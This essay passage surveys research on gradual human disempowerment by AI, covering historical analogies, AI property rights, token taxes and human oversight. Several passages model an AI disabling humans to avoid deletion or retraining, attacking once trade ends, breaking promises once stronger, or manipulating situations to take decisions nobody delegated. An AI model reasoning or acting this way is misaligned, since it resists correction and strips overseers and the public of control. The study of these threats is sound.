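A slow process leaves time to respond. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and if everyone stood to lose power, everyone would have a reason to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with every feedback making the danger worse, and that they leave out protest, political conflict and changes in how people understand what is happening to them.

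Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI might similarly cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". He also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

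This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, because strikes and mutinies work only while somebody needs the people taking part. Resistance would therefore have a much better chance before full automation than after it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives one reason why governments might act too late. They repeatedly turn to emergency relief for visibly collapsing industries while the slower decline in human influence continues.

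Even people who notice the danger have to cooperate to stop it. GideonF compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The owner of Hammer Co. would like every other firm to restrict its AIs while hers work freely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the same few states and companies would meet repeatedly, so they could punish cheating and make cooperation last, with AI helping them to negotiate. The outcome may depend on how much one side could gain by cheating once. The others could retaliate if it gained a few months' sales, but not if it gained a permanent lead.

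### Measuring human influence

In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim objects that the discussion leaves "control" poorly defined. Even now, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre, because of legal protections. Critics could also say that a few people already hold most of the power, for reasons that have little to do with AI. David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors, replies that he sees gradual disempowerment largely as a continuation of older trends. He says Duvenaud would put more emphasis on what changes once humans become redundant.

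Researchers have started to look for signs of lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in how people use language models in practice, and distinguishes it from merely deferring to an AI. The paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more deeply built into society, but suggests that the two are connected. If teams of people and AIs produce work that departs from human values, and still outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work will depart from those values.

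*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence on culture with four parts:

- how much of people's attention goes to AI-generated content
- how many decisions about what people see have meaningful human oversight, with more weight on channels that reach more people
- how much of their social time people spend with other people rather than with AI
- how varied AI-generated culture is in language, artistic tradition and values, compared with human culture

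For the second item, someone must have the authority to override the algorithm and must use it at least a minimum proportion of the time. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each AI handles. But if the override rate falls, people may have stopped checking the advice, or the advice may have improved. Researchers could tell the difference by inserting a few deliberate errors and counting how many of them people catch.

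Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between how much influence humans have now, scored from 0 to 1, and the chance that they will lose it permanently. They leave open how that influence is divided among people. If ten people commanded every machine on Earth, humanity could still score close to 1 on a measure that ignored distribution.

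## What happened to horses, oil-state citizens and others who were not needed

If premise 3 is right that a party loses leverage when others no longer need it, there should be historical examples. Animals, taxpayers and whole social classes have stopped being useful to those who relied on them, and some people have never been able to work. None of them faced machines that could do everything, so each case tests only part of the premise.

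### Horses and mules

The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88 per cent, according to Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007). Cars, trucks and tractors had taken over their work. On farms, the decline sped up. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) reports that numbers fell by 44 per cent in the two decades after 1920, by 46 per cent in the 1940s and by 57 per cent between 1950 and 1958. A study of southern farms in 1943 found that using tractors instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. The decline was slowest in the South, where labour was cheap and many plots of cotton and tobacco were too small to pay for a tractor. By 1956, two thirds of the American farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

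Many of the animals no longer needed became pet food. The number slaughtered for animal food at federally inspected plants equalled 6 per cent of the fall in the farm population in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956. Much of the remaining decline presumably came from farmers not breeding replacements for old animals that died.

The horse population later partly recovered as people kept horses as a hobby. There were 9.2 million in 2003 according to an industry survey, which Kilby considers the most complete of three rival estimates. The lowest, 3.75 million, covered only commercial farms. Counts from around 1960 may have missed many riding horses, which would make the recovery look bigger than it was. Even so, people evidently keep millions of horses out of affection now that few have any economic use, though owners still decide how many to breed.

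Wild horses depend on goodwill more directly. Until the 1960s, people could catch or kill them freely. Congress protected the herds on federal land in 1971, and the government has since limited their numbers with round-ups and birth control. In 2006, about 32,000 wild horses and burros roamed the western ranges, 4,000 more than the official target, and another 26,000 lived in holding facilities. Looking after the captured animals took up half the programme's budget. To save the cost of lifetime care, Congress had changed the law in December 2004 to let the government sell animals nobody would adopt, with no restrictions on what buyers did with them.

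Horses never owned property, voted or built their replacement. They also had little leverage to lose, because although one horse can refuse to pull a plough, horses can't agree to stop work together. We can therefore learn little from their case about how a party in charge might lose control, but more about what happens to a party already under others' control when it stops being useful. Most of the horse population disappeared within two generations, and its later recovery depended on what people happened to enjoy.

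### The rentier-state argument

People in oil states have more in common with people in an automated economy, because their governments don't depend on taxing their work. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it has little need to give citizens a say in return for taxes. It can keep taxes low, buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and pay security forces to suppress any remaining opposition.

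In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this argument to AI. States and companies that earn their income from AI would not rely on people for revenue, so they would gain little by investing in them. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $5,000 and later brings in $8,000 of extra tax. The government profits from teaching people even if it doesn't care about them. If machines do the work, the same year brings in no extra tax, and the government saves money by closing the school.

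Drago and Laine think the stakes would be far higher than in rentier states. Oil money pays for soldiers and officials but can't replace them, whereas AI might both fund and replace them. In his earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine uses "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money. He is concerned about people's collective position and their ability to change society, not only about inequality between rich and poor.

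### Does oil hold back democracy?

The analogy is useful only if oil has the political effects that the rentier-state argument predicts, and political scientists have disagreed about this for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals were too, but exports of other commodities were not. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments might use oil money to reduce the demand for democracy through low taxes and patronage, or to pay for stronger security forces. Or a country might grow rich on oil without the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

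In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil and authoritarian rule. Weak courts and little industry might make a country authoritarian and also leave it dependent on oil because it has little else to sell, in which case oil would not be the cause of its politics. To account for this, they compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also followed 53 resource-reliant states individually and concluded that resources might have harmed democracy in eight.

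Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of those with oil income above 100 dollars a person. With the threshold at 500 dollars, their rate was five times as high. Hardly any country produced much oil before the 1940s, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and took the profits themselves.

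Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo did not compare the 53 states with a control group. Most of those states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress, so the gains are no evidence that oil didn't hold democracy back.

The timing fits the rentier-state argument well. Oil can't free a government from relying on taxpayers while foreign companies keep the profits, so the effect should appear when governments start receiving the money, as it does. However, the period after 1980 also includes the collapse of communism, when many Eastern European countries with little oil became democratic. Andersen and Ross control for shocks that affect all countries in a given year, but this would not remove a shock that mainly affected countries with little oil. Some of the gap in democracy between oil-rich and oil-poor countries may therefore be unrelated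 to oil rents.

Studying what happens when oil production falls avoids part of this problem. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production to twenty years after it, measuring protests, repression and the competitiveness of elections. Once production started to fall, governments became more accountable to their citizens. Because the exact timing of a peak is hard to predict, governments are less likely to have changed course in anticipation of it. But production depends on policy as well as geology, and a regime in trouble might mismanage its oil fields and face more protests at the same time.

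There are many exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed the country's politics as resource-curse theories predict. Timor-Leste became a stable democracy despite depending on oil more than almost any other country.

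*Oil "Rents" and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz) suggests that research may be further from a consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) also reports no consensus on whether the curse exists, but finds substantial evidence for the narrower claim that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) likewise concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This is the best-supported finding, but it doesn't show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

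### Norway and what came before the oil

Some researchers think resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. That would explain why oil seems to have preserved monarchies in the Gulf without endangering democracy in Norway. Norwegians had had universal suffrage for more than fifty years when oil companies found the country's first large field in 1969, so they could already dismiss a government that kept the money for itself. Norway invests its oil profits in a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens, as Autor and Kausik note, whereas monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies.

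Evidence from many countries also suggests that earlier institutions matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found apparent evidence of a political resource curse when they did not control for institutions that already promoted democracy. Timor-Leste, however, had no strong institutions to begin with. Its main parties were committed to democracy, and none was powerful enough to dominate the others.

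This is encouraging for democracies that expect to automate, because their citizens would already have the vote. But Norway has always needed its citizens' work. Most adults have jobs and pay tax, and they staff the police, the army and the oil platforms. Norway is therefore evidence that voters can keep control of a large income they did little to produce while the country still cannot function without them.

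Authoritarian oil states still need people. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the shah's exports, and his government fell the following February. The government hadn't needed much tax from the population, but it depended heavily on a small group of workers, who sided with the protesters. A state that produced its oil with machines instead of workers would not have had this weakness.

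Citizens of oil states don't necessarily end up destitute. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is unfair to Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on subsidies and public jobs for their citizens. Most people in the Gulf monarchies live fairly comfortably but lack a say in how they are ruled, and retired humans might be in the same position.

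Irwin and his co-authors propose taxing the use of AI models to replace lost revenue from taxes on work, and want governments to pass such a law before they lose the incentive to do so. The tax could pay for schools and pensions, but it would not make the state depend on its citizens again. The state would live on income from machines, which is what makes the rentier comparison worrying.

### People who cannot work

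Rich countries support millions of people who produce nothing for the market, including small children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This seems to refute the idea that people must be useful to be safe, but their protection might come from votes, family ties or the workers who pay for it. Full automation would affect each of these differently.

Votes help protect pensioners, who are numerous and often turn out in larger numbers than the young. Their pensions are also partly deferred pay for work they have already done. Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889 partly because Bismarck's government hoped to draw workers away from socialism, so the workers' leverage helped to secure an income for people who were too old to have such leverage themselves. Children can't vote, but their parents vote on their behalf, and a state that needs labour has a selfish reason to keep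 its future workers healthy.

People who will never be able to work are a better test of what happens to those who are not needed, and they have been treated much worse. The Nazi regime murdered at least 200,000 disabled people and complained in its propaganda about the cost of their care. Relatives and clergy protested, and in August 1941 Hitler halted the programme of gassing patients, although doctors and nurses went on killing others with drugs and starvation. The protests probably influenced him because the regime wanted to keep up morale among a population it needed for the war. The patients had no leverage themselves, so they depended on pressure from other people, which saved only some of them.

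Dependants are much better protected today, and a good deal of that protection surely comes from moral conviction. But workers also have a personal stake in it, because almost every worker has parents or children, might become disabled, and expects to grow old. Suppose a nurse's grandmother lives on a state pension. If the government cancels it, the nurse can vote against the government, withhold her taxes or go on strike with her colleagues. If machines replace the nurse, she still loves her grandmother and can still vote, but she has no wages to tax or work to stop, and she depends on others for support herself.

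Full automation would put nearly everyone in the grandmother's position. The people who owned or commanded the machines would have family and friends among only a small part of humanity. If the machines themselves ruled, they would have no human relatives and would not expect to grow old as humans do. Unless developers had built in some equivalent concern, the machines would lack the ties that protect dependants today.

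### Nobles and samurai

Landed aristocrats lived off other people's work for centuries while ruling them, which shows that workers aren't the only people who can hold power. But aristocrats are a poor counterexample to premise 3, because others still needed something from them. Peasants needed access to their land, and kings needed them to raise troops, judge disputes and govern the countryside.

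The nobles' position weakened as others came to depend on them less. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that French peasants came to hate the nobles' privileges more once royal officials had taken over the work of local government. The nobles still collected their dues but no longer did much in return. The revolutionaries began to abolish those dues in August 1789.

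British landowners lost power more slowly and kept more of their wealth. From the 1870s, cheap grain from North America reduced the value of farmland, while industry created employers and workers who did not depend on landlords. Parliament gradually gave most men the vote, and in 1911 it ended the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Many aristocratic families still own large estates today because the state kept protecting their property after they lost control of the government.

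The fall of Japan's samurai resembles replacement by machines more closely than the fall of European landowners does. The samurai were hereditary warriors who received stipends in return for military service. In 1873, a new national government began conscripting commoners into its army. Three years later, it replaced the stipends with government bonds that paid many samurai much less. A large group of samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them.

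The samurai had a centuries-old legal claim to an income, but they lost it once the state had another army. By the time they resisted, that army could beat them. Individual samurai still often did well. Former samurai led the new government, and others became officers, officials and teachers. People replaced by machines able to do every job would not have other work to move into.

### Mitochondria and livestock

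Many very unequal species have formed lasting partnerships, and Mohseni considers whether these offer hope to a weaker partner. Mitochondria, the structures that produce most of the usable energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside a larger cell. They have survived there for well over a billion years, but most of their genes moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over them.

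*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, has no mitochondrion. Its ancestors had one and still needed it to assemble the small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require, but not to produce energy, which many organisms in oxygen-poor places do without mitochondria. They lost it after acquiring bacterial genes for another way to make the clusters.

Some other organisms that live without oxygen still have shrunken mitochondria that do little except build these clusters. A single job can therefore be enough to preserve a partner that has lost almost all its other functions. Similarly, a person who did the last few per cent of a machine's job might remain indispensable for a long time without influence over anything else.

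Evolution is a crude guide to how AI systems would behave, because a cell doesn't choose to discard a partner. A useless structure can disappear over many generations as mutations damage it and selection no longer preserves it. An AI that cared about people could choose to keep them for their own sake. The comparison is closer if nobody chooses the outcome, for example if competition gradually eliminates companies that spend money on people they don't need.

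In domestication, one species gains a large influence over the reproduction and care of another. Domestication has made livestock more numerous, but their keepers set the conditions they live under. People can also keep pets out of affection, even if the animals aren't useful. A well-loved dog may live better than its wild ancestors did, but it can't control its own breeding or overrule its owner. Mohseni points out that if humans had this kind of relationship with AI, they would be the domesticated partner. People who hope for a lasting partnership with AI usually want to avoid that role.

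### When unneeded parties keep their position

Groups that others did not need have often kept a decent life, even when they lost their leverage. Those that also kept power had something else that others had to respect. The landlords had land and, for a long time, the state on their side. Norwegians had votes in a country that could not run without them, and pensioners have votes and working relatives. Horses had only people's affection, which restored some of their numbers but gave them no say. None of these cases shows a group keeping control through other people's kindness alone.

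Rights clearly help if people have them before they stop being needed, but the samurai's fate shows that this is not enough. The samurai lost their stipends, which were much older than Norway's universal suffrage, because the Japanese government no longer needed them to enforce its decisions. Norway's police, soldiers and taxpayers were the same people who elected its government. Citizens of a fully automated democracy would have the vote, as Norwegians do, but like the samurai they would face a state whose army no longer needed them. There is no clear historical example of that combination.

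Oil states, pensions and aristocracies involve some humans' power over others, so they support premise 3 mainly as a claim about broad control. The animal cases involve different species, but in none of them did a dominant species lose its position because another species stopped needing its work. The historical evidence about humans as a whole is therefore indirect, and it comes from a handful of vivid examples. Groups that became unnecessary but kept their influence would be much harder to notice, which is a reason for some caution even about the pattern among humans.

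## Whether ownership, votes and law could replace work as a source of power

Many people already live comfortably although nobody needs their work. A retired couple can move abroad and live on their savings if the courts there protect their property. Hanson (2009) argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people could live among far more capable robots in much the same way. If he is right, premise 4 is doubtful, because ownership and law might protect people about as well as being needed does.

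Hanson compares choosing which robots to build with choosing a country to live in. Emigrants look for trading partners and protection from theft and violence, and care much less about what the locals value. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will have few skills to offer and will be like retirees, who mainly need others to respect their property. Hanson thinks robots could keep respecting it if they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, apparently because a robot that seized a retiree's shares would undermine the rules that protected its own property.

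The Portuguese Inquisition shows how this protection works and how it can fail. The Inquisition took all the assets of merchants it convicted of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants could not get it back, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants, according to an account quoted in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). The confiscations harmed people outside the persecuted group, as Hanson would expect, but they continued anyway. Robots could also agree to respect one another's property but not humans'. Japan's government ended the samurai's stipends without abolishing property in general.

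One commenter on Hanson's post asks why people who can build robots to obey the law would not give them other good values too. Developers would have to instil obedience to the law as well, so Hanson's proposal still requires some alignment, though perhaps less than making robots care about human welfare in general.

Hanson also expects people's retirement income to buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in a world that robots run, which is less than dominance.

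### Keeping a share of the capital

To stay in charge as owners, people would have to keep a large share of the world's capital as well as a good income. Few fortunes have lasted long enough to make this possible. Paul Christiano points out that most income goes to workers, so someone who owns 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of the world's output. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners also die, and their heirs and managers want different things.

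Machines that did all the work could remove most of these obstacles. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the capital would also own about 1 per cent of the machine workers, and would therefore receive about 1 per cent of all income. The owner could appoint a machine manager with exactly the same aims, and copies of it could run the fortune indefinitely. Christiano therefore thinks that whoever holds wealth shortly after human-level AI arrives may keep it for a very long time, although he calls this far from certain. People who owned nothing when their wages disappeared would have no obvious way to acquire anything later.

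Even large owners could lose their share of capital by spending. Suppose spenders and savers each own half of all capital, which returns 10 per cent a year. The spenders consume a fifth of their returns, so their wealth grows by 8 per cent a year, while the savers reinvest everything. The spenders own 29 per cent of the capital after 50 years and 14 per cent after 100. They have then lost most of their relative power, even though they are about 2,200 times as rich as they were at the start.

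The result depends on spending growing in line with wealth. If the spenders kept their consumption at its first-year level, their share would fall only to about 44 per cent and stay there. People who wanted to remain dominant could therefore do so by living slightly less comfortably, if they kept their spending down for generations. Their rivals might be a few very patient people or, if the law allowed it, AI systems. An AI's share would also fall if it spent its income on its goals straight away, but it would not need to pay for food, houses or children.

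Voters could tax the savers and share out the proceeds. But Christiano expects that machines that seem as sympathetic as people and argue as persuasively might win political representation in some countries. If machines could vote and their owners could choose their values, anyone could gain votes by building more of them. Elections would then tend to reflect the distribution of capital instead of correcting it.

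### Property rights for AI systems

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want AI systems to own property because they think this would make people safer. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, which can delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's can expect to be deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to disable humans first. People who foresee that have a reason to attack it first.

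Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

Contracts change the game by giving both sides something to lose. An AI might supply a cure for a disease in return for time on a company's computers. If each exchange is worth 3 points to both sides, 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than a successful attack. To make such deals worthwhile, the AI would need three rights:

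- to make contracts that courts enforce
- to own property, so that it can keep what it earns
- to sue people who damage it or its property

Companies, which are not human either, already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler remedies. Threatening AI systems with punishment would achieve little as long as they expect to be deleted anyway. If AI had a right not to be switched off, people would lose about as much as the AI gained, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right eventually. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI should be allowed to vote, but they oppose letting AI systems copy or improve themselves freely, or giving them extensive privacy. An AI with property could also pay fines, which would let governments regulate it directly, for example by forbidding it to buy weapons or political influence.

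There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups were roughly equal in ability, and neither was about to become useless to the other.

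Salib and Goldstein make an exception for what they call high-power systems, which could overpower humanity reliably and with little loss to themselves, and would have nothing to gain from trade. Granting or refusing these systems rights would make no difference. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to fit this description. They suggest that people could delay that point by keeping some means of crippling the production of advanced chips, since losing the chips would probably hurt an AI more than it would hurt people. They also accept that AI rights would stop protecting people if human work became worthless to AI. Trade in land or minerals could continue only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

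This second condition matters more here because it is the situation the pessimistic argument describes. The model works only if trade has no known end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, both would attack then. Each would therefore gain by attacking one exchange earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first exchange. Uncertainty about when trade will end doesn't necessarily prevent an early attack. Suppose each exchange has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, after which both sides attack. An AI can then expect about 3,000 points from trade and 1,000 from the final fight, less than the 5,000 it would get by attacking while people were still cooperating. The numbers are only illustrative, but an AI that expects people to become useless fairly soon has a weaker reason to keep the peace now.

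The proposal could therefore reduce the danger while AI still needs people, but it could also shorten human dominance. AI systems with property could become the savers in the earlier example, and people would then lose their majority of the capital without any war.

### Who enforces the law

Owning shares gives people power only if someone enforces their claims. When a company refuses to pay its shareholders, they can sue, a judge can order payment, and officers of the court can seize the company's assets. When a president loses an election and won't leave office, officials can ignore his orders and soldiers can refuse to defend him. Property and votes both depend on the people who do this work, most of whom also own something and vote.

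If machines enforced the law instead of people, much would depend on who could change their instructions. A defeated president who controlled the army's software could stay in office without anyone's agreement. He could leave the courts open and have the machines ignore any ruling against him.

However, institutions often outlast the conditions that created them. Britain's landowners kept their estates long after they lost control of Parliament. One explanation, from Salib and Goldstein, is that judges, police officers and soldiers follow the law by default because each expects the others to do so, and anyone who disobeys alone risks punishment. Changing the rules requires many people to agree on new ones, which is slow and difficult. A population might therefore keep its property and votes long after its work had lost its value, because nobody could organise the change.

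That explanation depends on having many independent people to organise. If copies of one AI model ran the courts, the police and the army, a single change to the model could alter the behaviour of all three at once. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that millions of copies with the same goals may be best understood as one decision-maker. A country could try to preserve the old inertia by having separate bodies control different models, but this would help only as long as nobody gained control of them all.

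Salib and Goldstein also note that foreign companies and non-citizens keep their contracts and property although they often cannot vote, which shows that a group can have secure property without political power. But they say governments avoid ruining these groups with taxes because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Foreign companies are therefore secure partly because they are useful, and people whose work nobody needed could not count on the same protection.

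Mohseni argues that any law still binding after people lose their leverage needs an enforcer. The enforcer could be another AI, in which case people depend on how much it cares about them, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Law therefore still requires a trustworthy enforcer, but it may make one easier to build, since a machine that upholds a written constitution is plausibly simpler to make than one that understands and wants what is good for everyone.

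### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

People might try to secure their future by striking a bargain with AI while it still needs them, but the AI may have no reason to keep its word once it is the stronger party. Suppose people now get 60 units and an AI gets 40, and more capable machines would raise the total to 1,000. Once the AI no longer needed people, it would keep 980 and leave them 20. People who foresaw this would stop AI development while they still could, and the AI would still get only 40.

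Both sides would prefer a deal in which people got 200 and the AI got 800. The AI could promise this, but people would have no reason to believe it, because the AI could break its promise once it was strong enough. Mohseni proves this more generally. If the AI could bind itself in advance to a later division, people would never stop a transition that could benefit both sides. An AI that cared enough about people would also solve the problem, because they could trust it to treat them well without a binding promise.

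A binding arrangement with AI would have to hold a party that might later be clever enough to escape it. Its terms would also depend on each side's bargaining power at the time of the agreement. People who waited until AI no longer needed them would have little to offer in return, so Mohseni recommends building such arrangements while people can still halt the transition. Likewise, if a few owners will soon be able to run the economy without anyone else, their promise to support everyone else is worth little unless it reduces their power to break it.

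AI systems may have equally good reasons to doubt human promises. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting them rights before they become dangerous. People would lose money by doing this, since they could otherwise take everything the systems produced, and accepting that loss is more convincing than merely giving an assurance. Some critics fear that nobody could reverse the decision. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite to withdraw the rights after a serious attack. That is probably true, but it makes the promise less convincing, because an AI might reasonably fear losing its rights for what another AI had done.

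### Taxes on AI use

Governments now get much of their revenue from taxing work. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula for the most these taxes can raise, as a fraction of national income: (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)). Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable pay responds to the tax. If *ε* is 1 and capital's share rises from 40 to 90 per cent, the maximum falls from 37.5 to about 9 per cent of national income.

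Their token tax would replace some of this money. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and produce, and companies usually charge by the token. A 10 per cent tax on a customer's one-dollar bill would raise 10 cents for the government. Companies can move their profits to countries with low taxes, but they can't easily move their customers, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also get revenue. The firms that rent out computing power would check how many tokens the AI companies had sold. It is less clear how to tax people who run a model on their own computers, and countries with leading AI companies might block the tax.

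The tax would apply only to final customers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. This avoids discouraging investment, but it makes the tax depend on people being the main consumers. If machine-run companies mostly sold to one another, the taxed part of the economy could become very small. Irwin and his co-authors deliberately leave out that more extreme case, in which AI consumes resources as well as producing them.

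Passing the law early, as they recommend, would only partly solve the commitment problem. Abolishing an existing tax is harder than introducing a new one, and for some years the state would still need its citizens enough to fear their anger. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the revenue for itself.

### Shares in the machines

Ownership could give people power as well as an income, because shareholders can vote on how a company behaves. An essay in The New Republic argues that displaced workers should own the machines that replaced them. It describes retraining and compensation as temporary relief, and argues that ownership could also replace some of the identity people got from their jobs. The essay discusses a proposal by the American senator Bernie Sanders to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, similar to the one through which Norway invests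 its oil money for its citizens. The fund would pay every American a dividend.

Control of the fund would matter as much as the dividend. If the government appointed its managers, a ruler who no longer needed the public could use the fund's votes for his own purposes. If citizens held the shares personally, he would have to take them from millions of people, but some would sell when they were short of money, which a fund could prevent. The fund would still have to limit its dividends. If it paid out a fifth of its returns while the other owners reinvested everything, it would lose its half of the capital as quickly as the spenders did in the earlier example. An American fund would also do nothing for people in other countries who lost their work to American machines.

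Spreading ownership before wages fall has an advantage over promising to do it later, because people would already hold the shares when they lost their bargaining power. They would only need to keep the shares, rather than persuade others to hand them over, but they would still need courts and police that recognised their claim.

### Pressure from displaced workers

These laws need political support, and workers who have lost their jobs are an obvious source of it. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, argue that the labour movement could force governments to agree on a lasting ban on frontier AI research. Their main concern is human extinction, but they think mass unemployment would move more people to act than warnings about a danger few have experienced. Unions could organise across borders, and small businesses and employers' organisations might join them if automation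 threatened their finances too.

Sterri and Skjelbred think this would require a sudden shock. If jobs disappeared gradually, governments could calm people with small concessions, and the unemployed might blame themselves for not learning new skills. A basic income and taxes on AI would reduce the hardship and could prevent the movement from forming. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while. They admit that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could instead bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely.

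The New Republic essay gives reasons to doubt that displaced workers would organise. Steelworkers shared a trade and a workplace, while programmers, paralegals and analysts are scattered and seldom think of themselves as labour. When companies stop hiring beginners, nobody replaces the people a profession loses. One experienced software engineer in the essay now mostly instructs AI programs and checks their work, and he seemed proud to have become an "AI manager".

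A backlash might also come too late, because AI could become dangerous before it puts many people out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that widespread automation should come first, because developers need to sell useful products to pay for the next generation of models. But in April 2026, well before any mass unemployment, the AI company Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly, according to Salib and Goldstein.

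Displaced workers could not strike, so they would need support from people whose work still mattered, such as electricians, chip technicians and soldiers, who might not feel threatened yet. If the movement succeeded, a ban, unlike a tax or a dividend, would keep human work necessary, so people would not have to rely on a promise from someone who no longer needed them. But governments would have to enforce the ban everywhere for as long as anyone could gain by breaking it.

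## Whether humans could keep automated systems in check

If no ban keeps human work necessary, people might still stay in charge by supervising the machines, much as a hospital director supervises surgeons without being able to perform surgery. According to premise 4, such oversight would protect people less well than being needed does. The usual reason given is that machines may become much better than people at making decisions.

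### Handing over decisions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to them.
3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to hand over, because their better judgment lets them manipulate situations.
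4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

People might hand over decisions to AI systems because they are cheaper or faster, even if their judgment is no better. Driving is an early example, since human drivers may soon be rare. The first four steps are enough for a conclusion about dominance, because the fifth concerns how good the future would be.

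Step 4 is doubtful because the number of decisions someone makes is a poor measure of control. A passenger in a driverless taxi leaves hundreds of steering decisions to the car but still chooses where to go. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. The passenger has given up control of the steering but not of the journey. She would lose control of the journey if the car took her somewhere else or if it broke down, although the car would not gain any control by breaking down.

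Delegation alone therefore does not disempower people, a view Sienicki and Sienicki share. Step 3 is a bigger problem, because a system that makes decisions nobody delegated to it may also prevent people from choosing or changing its goals.

Cotra compares people in this position to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults apply because the company is worth so much. The child doesn't already trust any adult, and he can't tell from interviews, trial periods or references which applicants are honest and which only seem honest. He has full legal authority over whoever he hires, but he doesn't know enough to use it well.

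### The case for continued control

People already own a lot of software that outperforms them, and they don't seem to lose power by using it. An airline's scheduling program can assign thousands of crew members to flights faster and better than any manager. The managers can't check every assignment, but they can see whether the planes leave on time, and change the program's rules or replace it if they don't. This is strong evidence that people can control a system without being able to do its job. It is weaker evidence that they could control systems able to mislead them or resist replacement, because scheduling programs do neither.

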